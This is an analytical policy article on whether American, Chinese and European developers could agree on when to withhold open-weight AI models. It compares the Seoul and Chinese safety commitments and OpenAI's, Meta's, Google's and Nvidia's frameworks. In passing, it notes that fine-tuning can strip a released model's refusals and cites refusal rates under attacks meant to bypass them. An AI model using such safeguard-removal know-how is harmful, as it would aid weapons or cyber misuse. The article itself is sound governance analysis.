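# Could US, Chinese and European Developers Agree on When to Withhold Open AI Model Weights?

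## What is a shared release threshold, and who would have to agree to it?

A release threshold is a condition, stated in advance, under which an AI developer will not publish a model's weights. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A shared release threshold would be one that several developers adopt together, so that none publishes a model the others would withhold as too dangerous.

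Developers in the United States, China and Europe all publish the weights of capable models, and each decides for itself when to withhold them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) surveyed the rules and company practices of the time and found no common standard for when to release weights, so one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published it with minimal evaluation. Many companies have made promises, including the Seoul commitments, voluntary AI safety pledges announced at a summit in May 2024. Governments began to set limits in 2026, such as China's draft Announcement No. 48, which would put large models' weights under export control. Neither the promises nor the government limits give developers in all three regions a single threshold to follow.

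### Why publication is final

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code. People often call such models "open source", although that term traditionally means that the data and code are available too. Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host.

An episode at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows that a developer cannot withdraw a model once others have copies of its weights. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that its new V4.1-Flash had overtaken the older V4-Pro, and that from 14 September its service would answer every request for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash. Customers of the service lost access to V4-Pro that day. But DeepSeek had launched the V4 series with open weights, so copies of V4-Pro on other people's servers could keep running. DeepSeek was simplifying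 its product line, but it would have had no more power over those copies if it had discovered that V4-Pro was dangerous.

A developer also cannot keep its safeguards in place. Safety training makes a model refuse certain requests, and Mistral, the French developer, reports that its Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That figure applies to the model as shipped. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new data, and Özcan and colleagues note that this can strip out safeguards at minimal cost. Users sometimes weaken them by accident. Licence terms help little, because a developer can seldom enforce them against a stranger with a copy. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, favours open-weight models but concedes that they have no "kill switch".

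Some of these models are too large to run on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and even the 1.4 terabytes left after compression to half a byte each is far more than a home graphics card can hold, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But a company or a state can rent or buy the machines, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion weights running on two desktop computers. Anyone with enough disk space can also keep a copy of a model they cannot run this year until the hardware gets cheaper.

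### Capability thresholds and proxy thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise not to publish any model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. A proxy threshold replaces capability with something easier to measure, such as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The developer might instead promise not to publish any model whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Other possible proxies are parameter count (in practice, the number of weights) and rank on a public leaderboard.

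A proxy is useful because two people can calculate it and get the same answer. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 50 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses compute as such a proxy to decide which models it presumes to carry systemic risk. But somebody has to disclose the inputs. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* could not determine from Mistral's documents whether that presumption applies to the company's largest model.

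A proxy such as model size can also become a less accurate measure of capability over time. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in its new family and says it beats the previous flagship. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and final release, and reports that the model's score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%, with no change in its stated size.

Parameter count is also ambiguous, because most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the weights are active at each step. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights in total and about 104 billion active; Mistral Large 4 has about one trillion and 52 billion; Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and 42 billion. A ceiling of one trillion total weights would block Kimi and allow Muse, but Mistral is close enough to the limit that its status could be disputed. A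 ceiling of 50 billion active weights would block both Kimi and Mistral. Özcan and colleagues still accept size as a rough guide to capability, which may be good enough for deciding which models need a closer look.

Capability thresholds measure what matters, but applying them requires judgement. Someone must decide what counts as "real help", for whom and compared with what, and then test the model thoroughly enough to find abilities that casual use would miss. Most developers with such thresholds set them out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. The document accompanying the model gives detailed results, but Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

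A threshold can also be relative, based on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible. This is sensible because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But once one rival publishes a dangerous model, the marginal risk of releasing a similar one falls towards zero, and the threshold no longer restrains anyone.

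### What the parties could promise

An agreement would also have to specify what a developer must do when a model exceeds the threshold. The strictest requirement is to withhold the weights permanently. The developer could still sell access to the model through its own service, where it can refuse users and correct mistakes, but researchers and businesses would lose the chance to study the model closely, adapt it, or run it on machines they control.

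Delay would be less of a burden on developers, and short delays are already common. Mistral opened Large 4 to users of its service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Moonshot waited twelve days, from 23 October to 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both had promised the weights at launch. A delay meant for safety would give other people time to prepare. Software makers, for instance, could use the model to find and repair their own flaws before attackers had unrestricted access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute, as Hedlin reports, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, so defenders with access to closed models already have a head start of months. A delay of a few weeks would hardly change that, but an agreed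 wait of half a year might roughly double it.

A third possibility is to publish weights only after outside tests. Özcan and colleagues argue for a similar system of release tiers, whose openness depends on the safety a developer has demonstrated. Outsiders already test some of these models. The consulting firm Booz Allen tried Mistral Large 4 on analysing source code for security flaws, and news.at reports, citing Mistral, that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities. Mistral does not describe either organisation as having a say over release, which they would need to make their tests a condition of publication. Such a condition could be combined with delay, so that developers withhold the weights until the tests are complete.

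Developers can also weaken a model until it falls below the threshold. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the published version solves 81% of the problems on a hacking test called xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. In the results that IT之家 reprinted, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, an open-weight model released in October, scores 85.7% on the same test. The test is an internal one, so the numbers should be treated with some caution. If they are roughly right, Moonshot removed an ability that anyone could already get by downloading its competitor's model. One developer's restraint doesn't lower the level of dangerous capability available to the public unless the others match it.

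### Whose assent would matter

Eleven developers stand out because they publish some of the most capable open models or plainly could. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed but publish others. Nvidia is best known for its chips but also builds the Nemotron family of models. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba and Xiaomi are large technology companies with many other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax specialize in AI. Mistral is the only European developer in the group.

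| Region | Developer | Latest general-purpose open release | Weights available |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 |
| United States | Google | Gemma 4 | by October 2026 |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 family | by December 2026 |
| China | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 |
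| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | by September 2026 |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 |
| China | Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 |
| China | MiniMax | M2 or a successor | from October 2025 |
| China | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September 2026 |
| Europe | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* gives the day of DeepSeek's update, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, gives the day for GLM-5.3. Google's and Alibaba's models were already available when Mistral and Hedlin, respectively, mentioned them, and either company may have released a newer one since. OpenAI and MiniMax may also have released newer models than gpt-oss and M2, which date from 2025. SiliconANGLE reported Xiaomi's release in September 2026.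 NVIDIA offers Nemotron 3.5 weights for download, and on 1 December it announced a Nemotron 4 family whose first model is due in early 2027. Mistral has since published Clipstral, a model for searching images, video and text, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. With only 1.24 billion weights, it is unlikely to reach any threshold.

Eleven is a manageable number of parties for a negotiation, but the list will change. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) stresses how many separate companies drive open-weight development in China, including Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy before it began publishing some of its flagship models. Interconnects counts models from 270 organisations. One of them, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, is outside all three regions and published a model of 375 billion weights in September 2026. Most of the 270 will never train anything near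 a sensible threshold. The few that might would have to join, or the parties would have to accept that organisations outside the agreement could release models above the threshold.

The mix of nationalities matters too. Hedlin argues that Washington and Beijing would agree more easily on safety standards for open-weight models if both countries had advanced ones, because each would give up something comparable. If the US had no such models to restrict, he says, its proposal would look like an attempt to hold back China's industry. He was arguing for public funding of American open-weight developers, so this point helps his case, but it's plausible. Three weeks after he wrote, Meta released Muse Spark Open, so an American company now has a good deal to lose from a low threshold.

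### Five conditions for an agreement

For a shared threshold among these firms to be feasible, five things would have to be in place.

A shared release threshold needs a definition precise enough that testers in Hangzhou and California would agree on whether a given model crosses it. It also needs a way to check models before publication, because nobody can undo a release. The checkers would need access to a model that its developer still regards as a trade secret.

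Each party also needs a reason to comply. A developer that withholds its weights may lose users to a rival that releases its own, so it will comply only if it expects the rival to withhold too or fears something worse than losing those users.

The agreement needs a lawful form. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits agreements that restrain competition. A pact among rivals to keep a product off the market is the kind of agreement it is meant to prevent, even when their motive is safety.

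Finally, a shared threshold needs *a body able to enforce it*, which would decide whether a particular model crosses the threshold and penalize a developer that releases it anyway. American AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and information. Blocking the release of a member's newest model would require a kind of authority that sharing research does not.

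## What have developers in the three regions already promised?

Seven of the eleven developers have promised, at least in principle, not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below an intolerable level. They did so by signing the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. The four that have not signed, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Xiaomi, are all Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign a separate set of Chinese commitments, but those contain no promise to withhold a model.

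Follow-through also differs by region. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their thresholds in a safety framework. All four American developers in the group have published one, but Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) had not when independent trackers last checked.

### What the Seoul text requires

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, signed by sixteen companies. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine American companies, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. The French company was Mistral and the Chinese one was Zhipu.

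Under paragraph II of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, a company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and may define them in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one published a model that the other would withhold.

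The signatories' thresholds might eventually converge, because the companies agreed to align them with any relevant international agreements their home governments have joined. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the end of the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. If those governments ever settled on numbers or definitions, the signatories based there would already have accepted that theirs should match.

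Under Paragraph IV, when a model reaches a threshold, its developer may keep developing and deploying it only if the company judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguard can do this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the closest that developers from all three regions have come to a common promise to withhold. The UK government highlighted the commitment at the time and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined.

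The text has no clause on publishing weights and mentions them only where signatories promise to secure the ones they have not released. Publishing a model's weights would most naturally count as deploying it. If so, the commitments are stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company must judge the risk that remains after safeguards and take foreseeable misuse into account. A model's trained refusals should count for little in that judgement if other people can remove them with further training. Signatories also promise to monitor their safeguards and add new ones as needed, which a developer cannot do for copies on other people's machines. But the text does not define "deploy", so a developer could dispute this reading.

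The definition of frontier AI gives open-weight developers an easier way to avoid the commitments, which apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, a developer could argue that its model is not a frontier model. Yet that model might have capabilities that alarmed people only months earlier, when only closed models had them.

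Companies also kept the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company can raise a threshold it finds inconvenient without breaking the commitments. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. An executive at a security firm told the magazine that the principles were vague and looked like "empty promises".

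### Which companies joined later

The list of signatories grew once. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official web page for the commitments, records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. These additions brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

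The organisers approached several Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Only Zhipu signed, but Singer does not think this necessarily reflects a lack of interest. He hoped that others would join before the follow-up summit in Paris, and MiniMax and 01.AI did so ten days after he wrote. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which matter more to a release threshold because their open models are strong, had still not signed by June 2026.

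### Who published a framework

Signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, then checked the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. It gave six of them an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, the US developer of the closed Claude models. The test was demanding, because a company could publish a framework and still fail, as Meta did. Mistral, which had not published one, was also among the ten.

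METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler record of who has published a framework. By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories had kept their promise to publish one. They included Nvidia, which METR had still listed as having no framework in March 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and six had no framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

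The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. Zhipu and Mistral still had not published a framework sixteen months after the deadline. For safety frameworks, the reviewers gave Zhipu a D- and Mistral an F. Among the companies that had published a framework, grades ranged from a D for xAI, Elon Musk's company, to a B- for Anthropic.

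Zhipu's D- is a little generous for a company without a framework. The reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team, which Zhipu says has more than ten technical staff. It was also the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only head of the nine companies to sign an open letter in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. But the institute criticises Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity".

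Mistral had the lowest overall score of the nine companies, although it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The institute mainly objects that Mistral's leaders play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most advanced models. The grades are matters of judgement, and a panel with a different view of extreme risk might have given higher ones, but it is a fact that Mistral and Zhipu have not published frameworks. They may have internal rules about what they would withhold, but outsiders cannot compare those rules with other companies' or notice when a company breaks them.

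Developers can also change their frameworks after publishing them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors do. One reviewer criticized every developer's framework for allowing strict rules to be set aside when rivals do not follow similar ones.

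This weakens the existing promises, but it also gives the companies a reason to want a shared threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that others can verify. Neither company has offered to slow or pause first. Their proposals concern development rather than the publication of weights, and they do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide that a company had met the terms.

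### China's own commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium of Chinese companies and other organisations, led the effort. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments. The ministry also guides the alliance, so the voluntary commitments have implicit government backing.

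The first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek is listed under its registered name, which is rendered in the English translation as "Beijing DeepQuest". MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu Technology, and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both sets of commitments. Moonshot and Xiaomi were not among the first signatories, so they are on neither list.

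| Developer | Seoul commitments | First signatories of the Chinese commitments | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | May 2024 | – | Published |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | – | Published |
| Google | May 2024 | – | Published |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | – | Published in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Not signed | No | Not covered by the trackers |
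| Z.ai (Zhipu) | May 2024 | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Not signed | No | Not covered by the trackers |
| Mistral | May 2024 | – | None by June 2026 |

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the English text of six commitments, several of which have close counterparts in the Seoul text.

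| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Define when severe risks would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic" baselines for safety risk |
| Model above the threshold | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | No equivalent |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment; use internal and external testers to look for severe and novel threats | Use expert testers before each release or update |
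| Outside evaluators | Consider their results, and those of governments, as appropriate | No equivalent |
| Internal responsibility | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a safety leader and set up specialised teams |
| Public disclosure | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures and model limitations, with no deadline |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
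| Open release | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

The Chinese commitments are the more specific of the two on some points. Only they include a clause about open release, which is understandable since many of the signatories publish their weights. But the clause does not specify which measures are appropriate, or whether withholding a model could be one of them. The promise to test before every release or update would also support a shared threshold. For large models, however, the commitments focus testing on general reasoning and decision-making, and on uses in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. They do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

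### Have the promises converged?

Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western developers had reached a surprising consensus. He pointed to promises that appear in both the Seoul and Chinese texts, such as expert testing, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal safety structures. Some of the wording is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. In his view, China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative before moving closer to the original. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI summit, two weeks after announcing its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

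The evidence supports Singer on how developers should prepare a model for release, but the Chinese text does not contain a promise not to deploy. A signatory must set a baseline for risk, but it has no stated duty if a model is worse than the baseline. A developer could find that its model gives real help to someone making a weapon, disclose the risk in the documentation and publish the weights without breaking any of the six commitments. Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what to do when a model crosses them, while the Chinese ones do not. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. This difference matters more for a release threshold than the similarities do, because the promise not to deploy is the part that would keep weights off the internet.

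The Chinese commitments may still have more influence in China than a voluntary promise would have elsewhere. Working groups of the same alliance made recommendations and drew up an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer reports that these became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance has not yet adopted a threshold, but if it did, the threshold might become law in the same way.

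In July 2025, CAICT and several partners launched a revised version of China's AI safety commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The revision added commitments on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). Companies would assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and take steps to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. These additions bring the text closer to the Seoul commitments' focus on severe risks, though the revision removed a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents. It still sets no threshold and includes no promise to withhold a model that exceeds one.

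CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the revised commitments into practice. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu among the signatories of the revision and gave them a little credit for signing. One of its reviewers criticized such commitments as generic. By June 2026, none of the three companies had published its own framework based on the commitments.

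### The White House accord

The newest promise is an accord signed by only American companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

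An external auditor could be useful if it checked a model before its developer published the weights. But the six companies in the accord had all already signed the Seoul commitments, and none of them is Chinese or European. Meta, for example, has made new promises about oversight that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have not.

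## Do the developers' published thresholds draw the same line?

The four American developers' published thresholds cover much the same dangers but draw different lines on how much help a model may give, to whom, and compared with what. OpenAI and Meta, whose documents are the most detailed, promise not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but they do not name a capability level above which they would never publish weights. Few safeguards survive publication, so keeping that promise will often mean withholding the weights, though each developer decides when it does.

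### What would stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research). A model is High in biology if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI judges this assistance against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It may deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

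OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for open release, but it treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment. It also calls for more demanding tests, because people who have the weights can train the model further. Open release affects the safeguards more than the testing. OpenAI lists three protections against malicious users: refusals that are hard to get around, monitoring that catches misuse, and access limited to people it trusts. Once anyone can download the model, OpenAI can't monitor its use or limit access, so it would have to depend on refusals, which retraining can remove. It would therefore struggle to justify publishing a High model under its ordinary rules, even though no rule forbids it.

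These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, last revised in April 2026, starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. One is the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to such an outcome. Meta may deploy a High model only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower.

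The April revision changed Meta's instruction for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but more models now count as High. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, which means being the essential factor in it. Now it only has to be a material factor.

Meta addresses open release more explicitly than OpenAI does. If it is considering publishing a model's weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. When Meta checks the safeguards, it assumes that attackers can also retrain the model, so a refusal rate that is good enough for a closed service may not be good enough for published weights.

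Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, the levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misaligned models. Each level has an approach to safeguards and a recommended level of security. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the biological level if it could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Much of the security guidance is about preventing the theft of weights, which suits Google's closed Gemini models but offers little help in deciding whether to publish the weights of a Gemma model.

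Nvidia's framework, published in 2025, scores a model's risk from one to five based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Models with higher scores get more safeguards and closer review. Intended use is a poor guide to the risk of an open-weight model, since the people who download it decide how to use it.

The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from outside the eleven developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which gives early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If it crosses a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors consider the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and the environment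 in which people use it, so they could treat open release as more dangerous. But the framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese company that has not adopted it.

| Framework | Main risk domains | Biological threshold | Test | Consequence | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Enables novices to create a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Automated tests, then expert or laboratory studies if needed | Deploy only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Same threshold, tougher tests |
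| Meta | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Substantially contributes to the spread of known medium-impact weapons to less skilled people | Automated tests, expert attacks on the model, studies with people | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower | Same threshold, tougher tests; assumes attackers can retrain the model |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Adds severe expected harm by people with low to medium resources (2025 wording) | Evaluations that give early warning of a level | Add safeguards and security | No separate level |
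| Nvidia | Include weapons and cyberattacks | Overall risk score from one to five | Scores for capability, use and autonomy | More safeguards and review as the score rises | Not one of the scored factors |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Seven, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | Yellow and red lines | Capability, threat source and deployment environment together | Yellow: controlled deployment. Red: suspend | Part of the deployment environment |

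Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are missing from the table because they had published no framework by June 2026. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro on cybersecurity, but that decision covered one model and does not commit the company to a threshold for the next. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. Filtering what users type into Mistral's service has no effect when people run the weights themselves.

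Signatories of the EU's code of practice, including Mistral, describe how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of OpenAI's document under that code. With a comparable summary from Mistral, readers could compare a European developer with the American ones.

### Where the wording leaves the answer open

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, so its size depends on what the person could have used instead. OpenAI sets its biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including "existing AI models".

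Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks using 2021 tools, 30% can with the best AI models already available, and 36% can with a new model. OpenAI would compare the new model with the 2021 tools and find an uplift of 26 percentage points, while Meta would compare it with the existing models and find an uplift of 6. OpenAI could reasonably call the model High while Meta called the difference too small to matter, even if their testers agreed on every result. Meta also looks at other evidence, such as how a model's performance compares with experts', and chooses which outcomes to worry about by considering what people could do without general-purpose AI. But neither company's document specifies how many percentage points of uplift count as "meaningful" or "substantial".

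The frameworks also describe different people. OpenAI's refers to a novice with some technical background, Meta's refers to small groups with low or moderate skill, and Google's 2025 wording referred to resources. Different frameworks might therefore place a wealthy group with no scientific training, or a poor graduate student, on different sides of the line.

Developers do not agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself uses two definitions. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the second definition but not the first. Both documents use the same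 description of the help a novice would need to receive, but testers using the lower figure would consider more scenarios, so they could find that a model enables a serious attack where testers using the higher figure would not. Meta gives no figure. It describes a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, and does not define "medium-impact".

Meta gives an example of how well safeguards must work, based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta would expect a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks designed to get around its refusals. A model could meet the second standard and still fail 60% of the time under such attacks. Monitoring might catch some of those failures on Meta's own service, but Meta could not monitor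 copies that other people run from published weights. Meta says it may require higher figures when the form of deployment increases the risk, but it does not specify a figure for open release.

OpenAI's framework leaves this to the judgement of a group of company leaders, whose recommendations senior management can accept or reject. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, made a similar complaint about security. It said OpenAI should specify which attackers it planned to withstand and, ideally, submit to transparent outside audits.

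Meta's cybersecurity test has a more exact threshold. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges and records how often at least one attempt succeeds. If the rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the model Moderate or lower. A model can reach 75% while solving each challenge on only 13% of attempts, because its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.87^10, or roughly 75%. Testers in different countries could run the same challenges and agree on whether a model had passed. But a model that exceeds 75% goes on to harder, more realistic tests, and Meta blocks the planned deployment until they are complete. It again takes judgement to decide whether a successful attack in those tests could lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

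### A worked biological case

A hypothetical developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. Tests show that the model gives novices substantially more help in making a known biological agent than either 2021 tools or any AI model now available. The model refuses most dangerous requests as shipped, but retraining would remove those refusals.

Under the Preparedness Framework, this model would be rated High if its help was enough for a novice to create the threat. OpenAI could offer it as a closed service with refusals, monitoring and restricted access. But monitoring and restricted access could not protect published weights, and the tests had shown that the refusals were fragile, so OpenAI would have to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that survived retraining. The Frontier Governance Framework leads to the same result. It would put the model in the second of three risk tiers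 and bar OpenAI from deploying it while the remaining risk was above an acceptable level.

Meta would rate the model at least High if the agent was medium-impact. It might rate it Critical, because that level includes a model whose deployment would uniquely enable an attack when Meta cannot reduce the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Here that context is open release, and no safeguard works against retraining. The same model might drop to High if Meta instead offered it as a closed service with effective safeguards. For weapons using high-impact agents, Meta's listed outcomes concern highly skilled people, so they don't cover a model that helps novices. Meta would presumably treat help for novices as at least as serious, but a shared threshold should not depend on that presumption.

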